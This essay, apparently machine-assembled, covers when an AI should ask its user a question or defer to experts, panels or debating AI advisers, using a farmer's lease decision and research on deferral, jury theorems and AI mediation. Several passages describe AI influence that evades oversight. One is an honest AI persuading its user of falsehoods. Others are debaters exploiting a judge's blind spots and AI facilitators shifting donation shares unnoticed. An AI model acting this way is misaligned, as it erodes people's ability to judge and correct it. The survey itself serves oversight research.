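# Handing an AI's questions to experts, panels or competing AI advisers

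## When an AI asks a question its user cannot answer

Instructions to AI assistants leave a lot unsaid, so an assistant sometimes has to either guess what the user meant or ask. Asking works well if the user knows the answer, but much less well if they know too little about the subject to answer, or to notice mistakes in the assistant's explanation of it. One type of remedy is to bring in a specialist, a panel, or other AI advisers who debate the question.

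The principal is the person on whose behalf an AI acts. (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word more widely to include the company itself and the businesses that build on its models, as well as the end user.) A disclosed question is one the AI puts to the principal because it is unsure what she wants or how to achieve it. The decider is whoever gives the answer the AI then acts on. A hand-off means passing the question to another decider, or to advisers who help the principal decide.

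### Ana's wet fields

Ana owns a farm and has told her AI to "protect the farm". The AI finds a wetland scheme that would lease her wet fields for 40 years. The lease would keep the land in the family but end farming on it. The AI estimates a 60% chance that the fields will become unfarmable within 15 years. It leans towards the lease and asks her whether to sign.

That question combines a factual question, whether the fields will fail, with a value question, whether Ana cares about the land or about the farming. Factual questions are about how the world is or what an action would cause, while value questions are about what a person wants and how she weighs one aim against another.

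A little arithmetic can combine the two. Suppose we score the outcomes for Ana from 0 to 10, using invented numbers. The outcome scores 10 if the family still farms the fields, and 0 if the fields fail with no lease in place and the family has to sell them. If p is the chance of failure, continuing to farm is worth 10 × (1 − p), which is 4 at the AI's estimate of 60%. The value of the lease, v, depends on what Ana wants. It is 10 if she only wants the land to stay in the family, and 0 if she only wants somebody to farm it. She should sign the lease when v is greater than 10 × (1 − p).

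Say v is 6, because she would keep the land but miss the farming. At a 60% chance of failure, leasing scores higher, 6 to 4. If the true chance is 30%, continuing to farm scores higher, 7 to 6. A mistake about either the drainage or her values can therefore lead to the wrong choice, even if the other is right. A hydrologist can improve the estimate of p, but it is much less clear who, other than Ana, can improve the estimate of v.

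### Why the AI asks

An AI that pursued a fixed reading of "protect the farm" would have no reason to ask Ana anything. It has a reason if it is trying to do what she wants and knows it may have misunderstood her. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. On his account, such an AI can still buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, because alignment concerns its motive and allows for mistakes. The AI should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the choice matters to Ana, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge this too, and stay silent when it should have asked.

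Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) turned this weighing into a procedure in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user intends. It simulates the answer she would give to a possible question, estimates how good its next action would be after that answer, and subtracts the effort she would spend reading and replying. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once.

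In Ana's case, suppose the AI thinks v is equally likely to be 10 or 0. If it acts now, it will sign the lease, which is worth 5 on average, while continuing to farm is worth 4. If it asks and she gives the true answer, it will sign when v is 10 and choose farming when v is 0, for an average of (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. Asking raises the average by 2 points, minus the trouble of answering, so the AI asks.

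Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that an assistant often doesn't need to ask when the user can easily correct it afterwards. Ana would not have that chance with a 40-year lease, and even if she did, she would first have to notice that something had gone wrong.

Some assistants rarely ask clarifying questions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) attributes this partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that it says encourages single replies that people rate highly instead of clarifying questions. But some deployed systems do ask. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic figures showing that on complex tasks its programming assistant, Claude Code, pauses to ask people questions more often than they interrupt it. For software that connects directly to Claude, the same figures show some form of human oversight on 87% of the model's actions in simple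 tasks and 67% in complex ones. If this pattern is general, harder tasks get less human oversight.

### Why an honest question may not help

In the calculation above, Ana answers accurately, as did the users in the experiments. In a simulated kitchen, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. But these users were programs answering from a list of the true preferences, and the assistant has not yet been tested with real people.

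The underlying theory makes the same assumption. Researchers usually model the situation as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explicitly assumes that the human knows the objective and the robot does not.

Asking can do harm when the user doesn't know the answer. Suppose Ana has no idea whether she cares more about the land or the farming, says whichever comes to mind, and the AI takes her at her word. Half the time it signs the lease, which is worth 5 on average, and half the time it continues farming, which is worth 4. The overall average is 4.5, lower than the 5 it would have reached by signing the lease without asking. Ana also comes away believing that she made the decision.

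*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot helping a person who is still learning what she wants. She chooses repeatedly among options and discovers their rewards only by trying them, while the robot sees her choices but never the rewards. If the robot assumes she already knows what she wants, and so repeats her most frequent choice, the pair can get stuck permanently with an inferior option. A robot that allows for her learning can do better by having her try options she would have passed over. This is encouraging for choices that can be tried repeatedly, such as the paper's example of desk layouts, but Ana gets only one try, and it lasts 40 years.

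Ana is even less able to judge the facts. She can tell the AI about her family, but she cannot check its drainage model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a similar situation as a game. The human turns to the AI because she cannot identify better options herself, while the AI does not know her utility, the measure of how much she values each outcome.

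A user who cannot answer an AI's question could cross-examine the AI. Christiano defended something like this in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), an essay on what it would take for an AI to help its user and leave her in control. He suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve, then probing with related questions, because an AI with a hidden purpose would have to maintain an elaborate set of lies. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, replied by describing a fully honest AI with no hidden purpose that overrates certain kinds of argument and presents its case so clearly that it becomes very persuasive. The user questions it at length, gets honest answers, detects nothing wrong and ends up convinced of something false. Dai was thinking chiefly of values, but added that the same could happen with a belief about facts or a strategy.

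Christiano largely granted the point. He answered that people who must settle a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI, and that he was not aiming for an AI that removes this risk. Dai objected that this made Dai's demand sound unrealistic, when he only wanted an AI as competent about values as it is about science. They disagreed about how urgent the problem is, but neither claimed that questioning an honest adviser reveals its honest mistakes. Ana faces this difficulty. If the AI has misjudged how fast the water table is rising, it will sincerely explain its mistaken estimate to her at whatever length she likes.

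### The detection gap

The principal's inability to notice when an AI more capable than she is has got something wrong is the detection gap. One formula gives its consequences:

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The error rate is the share of disclosed questions on which the AI favours the wrong option. The catch rate is the share of those wrong recommendations that the decider notices and rejects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error rate is 20% for questions like the one about the wet fields, and that Ana's catch rate is 10%. Out of 100 such questions, the AI favours the wrong option on 20, Ana catches 2 of those, and the other 18 end in a mistake that nobody notices (0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18).

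A decider who caught half of the errors would bring the 18% down to 10%. Leaving Ana in charge and halving the AI's error rate would bring it down to 9%. Improving the AI is therefore an alternative to a hand-off, and a hand-off is worth the resources it takes only if it compares well with that alternative.

The formula does not count false alarms. Someone who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject the eighty good ones. The formula also works only if "wrong" has a settled meaning. For the factual question it does, at least in principle, because the fields will either fail or not, and one can check a forecaster's odds over many such cases. For the value question, the standard has to be something like what Ana would choose if she understood the matter, which raises the same difficulty again. Armstrong imagines an ageing, partly senile billionaire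 who wants help deciding as he would have in his prime but has a flawed picture of what he was like then. It is hard to say which version of him the answer should satisfy.

### Four places where a hand-off can fail

Sending a question to a better judge helps only if the AI states the question clearly and receives the answer.

1. What the AI discloses, and how it words it. Armstrong's billionaire asks his valet for the family albums while he divides his estate among his grandnephews. By choosing which photographs lie on top, the valet can tilt the will without saying anything untrue. "Do you want to keep the land in the family?" and "Do you want to stop farming the wet fields?" describe the same lease, and might well get different answers.
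2. Who receives the question. A drainage engineer and a wetland ecologist could both claim to be the right specialist for Ana, and an AI that picks between them has already gone some way towards picking the answer.
3. How that decider judges. The new decider's catch rate takes the place of Ana's in the formula. It may be higher, and it may not be much higher if the AI knows more than the specialist as well.
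4. What comes back to Ana. She might receive a bare verdict, a verdict with reasons, or a lesson in how to think about the choice. In another of Armstrong's cases the billionaire wants to learn what makes a charity good before he gives to one, and his ideas on the subject are so vague that whoever teaches him largely decides what he will come to value.

If each of these four points went right nine times in ten (again an invented figure), independently of the others, the whole chain would go right about 66% of the time (0.9^4). Even a very good decider at the third point cannot fix a question that was slanted at the first.

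### What a hand-off is for

People who recommend a hand-off may want a correct outcome, in which the AI does what in fact serves Ana best, or they may want Ana's own informed judgment, in which she decides with an understanding of the options and what is at stake. She can have either without the other. She might sign what an excellent hydrologist recommends and be right without knowing why, or she might understand everything, choose to farm on, and lose the fields. The formula for undetected errors measures only whether the outcome is correct.

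In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel asks what an AI should do when the person it serves lacks important information or reasons badly. Anthropic, in its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how it wants the model to behave, asks the model to treat users as intelligent adults "capable of deciding what is good for them". Seth Herd, who writes on alignment, is concerned about relying on users' instructions. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he considers AIs told to "do what I mean and check" and argues that doing what people say makes safety depend on people, whom he calls notoriously unreliable.

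Ana could hand the question to a specialist, a panel or competing AI advisers. A specialist knows the subject better than she does and so should catch more of the AI's errors. A panel pools several people's judgments, so one member's mistake need not decide the answer. Competing AI advisers look for weak points in each other's recommendations. They can do this in a debate, where two of them argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, or by advising Ana while pursuing different aims.

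Critics reply that the detection gap remains when the question is handed to someone else. In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, defends debate as promising but explains how it can go wrong. If the judge makes systematic errors, the debaters can steer their arguments towards the judge's blind spots. He argues that a jury helps when its members' errors are fairly unrelated but can make matters worse when they share a bias. Similarly, a hydrologist who learned from the same flood models as the AI might share its biases and miss its errors.

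The other disagreement is about the value question, whether Ana cares about the land or the farming, and a better catch rate would not resolve it. One view is that a proxy, someone who tries to answer as Ana would, could tell the AI. The opposing view is that nobody else can settle the question for her, however well they know her or the fields.

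## The case for handing the question to a specialist

To find out for herself whether her wet fields will fail, Ana would have to learn some soil science, dig test wells and study the flood models, and the lease offer might well lapse before she knew enough to judge. People who favour a specialist point out that almost everyone is in this position on almost every subject, and that it is usually sensible to rely on those who know more.

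### Relying on someone you cannot check

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), starts with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He proposes that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. Ana could have good reason to believe the soil scientist because of the scientist's training and the surveys she has carried out, even without having the scientist's evidence about the soil.

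Hardwig thinks this holds even if Ana could never do the scientist's work, judge its quality or follow the explanation. If she thought for herself about everything, he argues, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in it was reached. If people could know only what they had checked personally, nobody would know the paper's result.

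Ana can still raise objections, but Hardwig says the specialist has to judge whether they are good ones. She may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the specialist is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Hardwig admits that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious incompetents, but he holds that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than Ana's own. If the best experts disagree, he offers no method for choosing between them, so she must suspend belief or, if she has to act, choose on a basis he accepts is not rational.

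Hardwig says Ana's reasons for trusting the scientist are not evidence about the soil, which leads to the odd result that she can know something without any evidence for it. Almassi (2007) rejects that claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, but agrees that experts depend on one another. On either view, Ana can rationally rely on the scientist.

A bigger difficulty is that Hardwig compares an expert with a layperson, while Ana also has an AI. If the AI knows more about wet soils than the soil scientist does, his argument seems to support deferring to the AI. The case for a specialist therefore requires a way to compare the specialist with the AI.

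### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers study this comparison under the name "learning to defer". In an older method, rejection learning, a model passes on any case where its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that whoever receives the case may do worse than the model. In their example, a model is poor at spotting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should have answered despite its low confidence. They proved that rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer, and that the two are equivalent if the person taking over performs equally well on every case.

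Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule and a way to train a system towards it. With a cost for asking included, it works like this:

1. The system estimates how likely its own best answer to this question is to be right.
2. It estimates how likely the expert is to be right about the same question.
3. It subtracts the cost of asking from the expert's figure.
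4. It hands the question over if the result is higher than its own figure.

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time on questions like Ana's and a hydrologist is right 85% of the time. Asking the hydrologist carries a penalty of 0.05, which makes it as bad as a five-point rise in the chance of error. Then 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, which is more than 0.70, so the AI should hand the question over. If the hydrologist were right only 65% of the time, the result would be 0.60, and the AI should answer the question itself. It should also do so if the hydrologist were right 73% of the time, slightly more often than the AI, because 0.73 − 0.05 = 0.68, which is still less than 0.70.

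These accuracies are for one kind of question. A hydrologist who is right 85% of the time overall might be right only 65% of the time on peat, so the AI should answer the peat questions itself and send the hydrologist the rest. Mozannar and Sontag train the answering and deferring parts together, so that a model of limited capacity can concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak. They also allow for experts who have information the model lacks, such as a hydrologist who can walk across Ana's fields.

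### Where the expert's score comes from

The rule needs the 85% figure, and the system can only get it from questions whose answers somebody already knows. Mozannar and Sontag train on examples that each contain a question, the true answer and the expert's answer. For Ana's question, the examples would be old forecasts about wet fields whose outcomes people have since seen.

Such records may be short. If a hydrologist got 17 of 20 past cases right, her score is 85%, but the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so her true accuracy could easily be 77%. After the deduction for asking her, that would leave her only two points ahead of the AI.

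Choosing among several experts takes still more data. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that the usual training methods need every expert's answer to every example, and looks for ways to train with fewer answers. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can make the trained system worse, even though in theory a larger pool can only help, since the system can always ignore the added experts.

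The reason is that a common training method treats "ask expert 1", "ask expert 2" and so on as extra answers, which compete for probability with the ordinary ones. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.20. With one expert who is right 85% of the time, the method divides both figures by 1.85, giving 0.38 and 0.11. With eight such experts, it divides them by 7.8, giving 0.09 and 0.03. The smaller gap makes it harder for the system to learn which answer is right.

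Liu and colleagues tested this on two datasets with real human experts. On Chaoyang, the error rate of a standard method rose from 1.3% with two experts to 3.4% with eight. Their own method also depends on known answers, but it credits only one expert per training example, the one the system trusts most among those who answered correctly. Its error rate on Chaoyang rose less, from 1.2% to 2.0%. On the other dataset, MiceBone, its error rate fell from 15.2% to 13.4%, while the standard method's rose.

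Some systems build up the record while they are in use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The system finds out whether the model was right only on the questions it passes on, so a few lucky answers early on could lead it to stop consulting the experts and never find out that it had overestimated the model. The method therefore starts with the most pessimistic assumption about the model's accuracy and becomes less pessimistic as the experts' answers come in.

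It also counts the delay that each new question causes for later ones. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 and asking carries a penalty of 20. The system should ask whenever the model's accuracy is below 1 − 20/100, or 80%. If a long queue raises the penalty for asking to 40, the threshold drops to 60%, and a model that is right 70% of the time should answer by itself. This calculation is simple because Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. Madras and colleagues had introduced learning to defer because experts are sometimes wrong.

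### Asking a mentor before an irreversible step

Trial and error is a poor way to learn when mistakes are hard to undo, as with a 40-year lease. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines what an AI can achieve when some mistakes are irreparable but it can consult a mentor. The AI faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what she would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of getting through the whole series is the product of those chances. If each action is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them is only about 37% (0.999^1000).

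Their first result is that if the AI asks about a shrinking share of situations, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. This is because there can be so many unrelated kinds of situation that the AI never asks about most of them and has to guess.

The outlook improves under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor decides by a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The second, called local generalisation, is that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The algorithm then imitates the mentor as well as it can. It asks her at random from time to time, and whenever a situation is too unlike those in which she chose the action it is considering. As the series of situations gets longer, the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe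 and the AI's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of situations in which the AI asks.

The paper left open whether an AI could do something similar when its actions permanently change what it can do later and it must also achieve good results. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, both the AI's total shortfall against its benchmark and its number of questions can grow more slowly than the time it spends acting.

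The 2024 guarantee ensures only that the AI's chance of getting through the series safely is close to the mentor's, whether that is 99% or 60%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists. The guarantee also concerns long series, while Ana has one lease to decide on. It better suits an AI that advises thousands of farms and refers the unfamiliar ones to a hydrologist.

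### Specialists as the yardstick

Some experiments on supervising AI use specialists to check the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed their design, known as sandwiching, in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI without the experts' help, and the experts then grade them.

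Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with a chat assistant of the time. Participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story with only five minutes per question. With the assistant's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than unaided. The experiment was small, with results from four people on each task after the researchers excluded a fifth from each group for doing too well without help to count as a non-expert. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts.

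The design assumes that the experts have all the skill the task requires and judge in good faith. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as the best supervision available, so this kind of experiment cannot reveal a mistake that the experts share with the AI. A commenter on Cotra's post raised the related objection that people cannot reliably evaluate outcomes and may end up with a system that looks good to its supervisors but isn't.

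Sandwiching supports handing a question to a specialist only where the specialist still knows more than the AI. It is meant to find methods that will work without experts, once AI systems outperform the best of them. With such a method, Ana would question the AI more effectively herself instead of hiring someone.

### What a hydrologist could do for Ana

In the earlier example, Ana caught only 2 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations per 100 questions. A hydrologist who caught 60% of them would catch 12 and miss 8, so undetected errors would fall from 18% to 8% of questions. If Ana were still deciding, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 20% to about 9% to achieve the same result.

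The hydrologist prevents 10 mistakes per 100 questions, so she is worth hiring if a consultation costs less than a tenth of the harm done by a typical mistake. That assumes she raises no false alarms. If she also rejected one in eight of the AI's 80 good recommendations, she would add 10 new mistakes and cancel the gain, assuming Ana would otherwise have accepted all 80.

These arguments concern only the factual question. Hardwig limits his to claims for which there is evidence, and he mentions in a footnote that he has treated moral reasoning elsewhere as a dialogue between presumed equals. But not all his examples stay within that limit. He believes on others' authority that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, and "enough" depends partly on how much risk a person is willing to accept. Learning to defer has a similar limit because it needs examples with known answers, and there is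 no known answer to how much Ana would mind giving up farming.

How much a specialist's factual advice helps can also depend on the value question. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the general rule that asking an expert is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce losses by more than the fee. Suppose the AI expects the hydrologist to put the chance of failure at either 30% or 70%, and considers 70% three times as likely. The weighted average is 60%, which is the AI's present estimate.

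If the lease is worth 6 to Ana, she would sign it without further advice. With the hydrologist's advice, she would keep farming if the figure were 30%, which is worth 7, and sign if it were 70%, for an average of 6.25. The advice is therefore worth 0.25 points before the fee. If the lease is worth only 2 to her, she should keep farming whichever figure the hydrologist gives, since farming is worth 7 at 30% and 3 at 70%. The advice would then be worth nothing to her, however accurate it was.

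## The case for handing the question to a panel

If Ana relies on one hydrologist, she will repeat that hydrologist's mistakes, whereas a panel can outvote a member who is wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, expressed this idea mathematically in 1785.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a group that votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every member has the same chance of voting correctly, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make the others more or less likely to be mistaken. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

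Take five members who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three members are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. So the panel is right 68% of the time. A panel of 25 would be right 85% of the time, the same as the single hydrologist in the earlier example.

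If each member is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the majority a 32% chance of being right with five members and a 15% chance with 25. The larger panel does worse because its majority is more likely to choose the wrong answer that most people favour.

This matters for the detection gap because people may well be right on most questions overall and still be wrong on most of those where a capable AI is wrong. Ana catches 10% of the AI's wrong recommendations. A majority of five people like her, judging independently, would catch fewer than 1%. The panel could instead reject a recommendation whenever any member objects, which would raise the catch rate to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). But if each member also objects to 5% of the good recommendations, the panel would reject about 18 of the 80 good ones. It would then make 30 mistakes per 100 questions, compared with 22 for Ana alone.

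A panel that mixes strong and weak members can also be less accurate than its strongest member alone. If a hydrologist who is right 85% of the time votes with two neighbours who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 77% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that the best rule for independent voters gives more weight to the more competent ones. Under that rule, the hydrologist would overrule both neighbours, so Ana might as well ask her alone.

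Independence is hard to achieve, even with a secret ballot, because members who have read the same misleading survey will tend to make the same mistakes (correlated errors). Suppose the shared evidence is sound on 80% of questions and misleading on the other 20%, and each member is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. A panel of five then reaches the right answer 70% of the time, and no panel, however large, can do better than 80%.

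Ana also needs more than a yes or no about the fields, because her choice depends on the chance of failure. A panel can average its members' estimates of that chance. The statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess of an ox's slaughtered weight at a 1906 cattle fair was within 0.8% of the truth. Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't correct a bias they all share.

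### What discussion adds

Ana's budget buys a fixed number of working hours, which the members of a panel would have to share. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström 2024) compares one person who studies a question for the whole time with three who each get a third of it. In its simplest model, people start at 50% accuracy and improve in proportion to the time they spend. Suppose the full budget would bring one person to 80%. Three people would reach 60% each, and their majority would be right 65% of the time. If working together let them learn twice as fast, they would reach 70% each and 78% as a majority, still slightly below the one person's 80%. At three times the speed, the majority would reach 90%. So under a fixed budget, a panel's advantage has to come from what its members learn from each other.

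Panel members can learn a good deal from each other if they know different things. On a question about drainage, for example, a neighbour may remember when somebody last cleared the ditches, while a hydrologist has the water-table readings. Once they share this, each has more evidence to judge from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that discussion usually improves individual judgments, though it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people follow whoever spoke first.

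In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) work out when sharing evidence leads a group to the right answer. Their model has two options and a fixed set of facts, most of which support the better option. Each member starts with a few of these facts, chosen at random, and backs the option that most of them support. The group votes, and anyone who disagrees with the majority then shares all her facts for her own side. Everyone takes these into account, and the group votes again. Members of the majority stay silent because they see nothing to correct. The discussion ends when everyone agrees or the dissenters have nothing new to add.

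One of their examples has three members and nine facts. If we apply it to Ana's fields, five facts point to failure and four suggest the fields will hold up. Two members each know two facts that point to failure and one that doesn't, so the first vote is 2 to 1 for failure, the better-supported answer. The third member dissents and discloses two facts suggesting that the fields will hold up. The other two now each know three facts against failure and two for it, so they switch. The vote is now unanimous and nobody has a reason to say more, so the discussion ends on the wrong answer without anyone having disclosed a fact that points to failure.

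For very large groups, Bauer and Haret prove that the outcome depends on how much each member knows at the start. With 100 facts, 60 for the right answer and 40 for the wrong one, the discussion almost certainly goes as follows. (The numbers are odd, which rules out ties in the members' initial evidence.)

| Facts each member starts with | Course of the discussion |
|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | The first vote is right. Dissenters disclose all 40 facts for the wrong answer, which outweigh anything a member already knows. Everyone switches and the discussion stops there. |
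| 41 to 63 | The majority switches to the wrong answer, but a few well-informed members hold out. They disclose the 60 facts for the right answer and everyone switches back. |
| 69 to 79 | Most members know enough to keep to the right answer after hearing the other side, and the discussion ends. |
| 81 or more | Everyone is right from the start. |

In the first row, the group would have done better to vote without discussion. Bauer and Haret suspect that this row is the more realistic one, since people seldom study a question that thoroughly before forming an opinion. In their simulations, groups whose members knew little did better when facts supporting the right answer were somewhat harder to find. Supporters of the right answer then started out as a minority, so they had a reason to speak.

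The model gives every fact equal weight, and nobody in it hides a fact or refuses to believe one. The theorem doesn't cover a panel of five, although the three-person example shows that small groups can fail in the same way. The failure comes from the rule that only dissenters speak. If a moderator asked every member for every relevant fact, they would all see 60 facts on one side and 40 on the other, and choose correctly.

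### How real panels work

Organisers of public panels try to bring out both sides from the start. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, they survey a random sample of the public and give participants balanced briefing material. The participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups, put questions to experts, and answer the survey again. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members, meets for longer and votes on recommendations.

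Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which began work in 2016, had 99 members chosen at random to reflect the population and was chaired by a Supreme Court judge. It spent five weekends on the clause of the constitution that banned almost all abortions. Members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, and discussed the evidence at tables with facilitators. In April 2017, 64% of those voting recommended that abortion be legal without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters voted to remove the clause.

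The two votes were on different questions, so the similar percentages don't show that the assembly predicted the referendum. And no one can check its recommendation against a known right answer, the way they could check a forecast about Ana's fields. The assembly had authority partly because its members were a sample of the people who would live under the law.

Serving on a panel like this takes a lot of time and effort. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that people with more time and resources can be over-represented, and that such meetings don't scale to very large groups. Several of these researchers had already tried using AI to make deliberation take fewer resources.

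### AI as mediator

In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an experiment in *Science* with a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked with groups of up to five people in the UK on questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
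3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system runs a simulated ranked-choice election among them.
4. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system writes revised statements and the participants vote again.

Each question took about 15 minutes. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), and the groups ended up less divided than they began. After the round of criticism, the AI tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. Tessler and colleagues say the design deliberately put aggregating opinions fairly ahead of assessing their substance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI could find wording a group would endorse, but not whether the group's view was correct.

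Volpe argued in 2025 that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the goal of deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 1,850 Germans surveyed were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI facilitated it, although the survey didn't test what an AI facilitator would produce. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator doesn't save participants any work, because they still have to read, write and come back. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

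Later experiments put the AI into live discussion, with less encouraging results. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to split a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. Each discussion lasted only five minutes. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, yet participants preferred having them, mostly because they felt the discussion was more inclusive, though measures of who took part showed no improvement. The facilitators also moved the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. Longer discussions might go differently, but a group's satisfaction with its AI facilitator is poor evidence that the facilitator did not influence the decision.

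### What a panel could tell Ana

A panel could help Ana a lot with the factual question. A hydrologist, a drainage contractor and a neighbour with similar land each know things that the others don't, and a moderator can make sure they all share them. The panel should only answer the question about the fields, though, because voting on the lease as a whole can give a different result from voting on its parts.

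The value question doesn't fit Condorcet's theorem so easily, because the theorem assumes there is an answer that is correct whatever the panel decides. Suppose that 60% of people, in Ana's place, would care more about keeping the land than about farming it. A panel of five strangers who each voted by their own preference would then favour keeping the land 68% of the time. The calculation is the same as before, but the 68% is now how often the panel's majority matches the most common preference, and it would be the same even if Ana cared only about farming.

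Some jury theorems apply to people who vote for what suits them personally. Under suitable assumptions, the majority tends to find what is best for most of the voters. That would help a village decide on a shared drainage scheme, since all the voters would have to live with the result. But Ana is the one who has to live with the decision about her lease, so her friends and relatives could instead vote on what she would want. That question has a right answer if her wishes are settled, but the panel helps only if each member is right about her more often than not.

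Defenders of panels can reply that Ana needn't let the panel decide. The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls much of good deliberation "deliberation within", meaning that a person takes in new information, weighs it and imagines how others see the matter. In citizens' juries he studied with Simon Niemeyer, members' attitudes shifted more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal group discussion. Ana could get the briefing, hear the witnesses and then make up her own mind.

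A panel could change her decision by raising a consideration she had overlooked. At a 60% chance of failure, continuing to farm is worth 4 to her and the lease is worth 6. Suppose a farmer on the panel who signed a similar lease tells her how much he misses the work, and she realises that she would feel the same. If the lease is now worth only 3 to her, she should keep farming. She still decides for herself how much weight to give what he told her.

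*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. In the experiment, 1,173 people discussed a disputed public policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, without pushing them towards a view. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups' and 0.27 higher than the writing groups', and the chatbot users reported understanding their opponents better. A language model scored the discussions for qualities such as justification and respect, so the result doesn't show that anyone reached a sounder judgment or came to know their own wishes better.

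Ana would also depend on whoever picks the witnesses and runs the meeting, since they could influence her view much as the AI facilitators influenced the donations. If the panel ends with a vote, she may well let the majority settle a question about her own life. She could ask the members for their reasons without holding a vote.

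## The case for having two AI advisers debate before a judge

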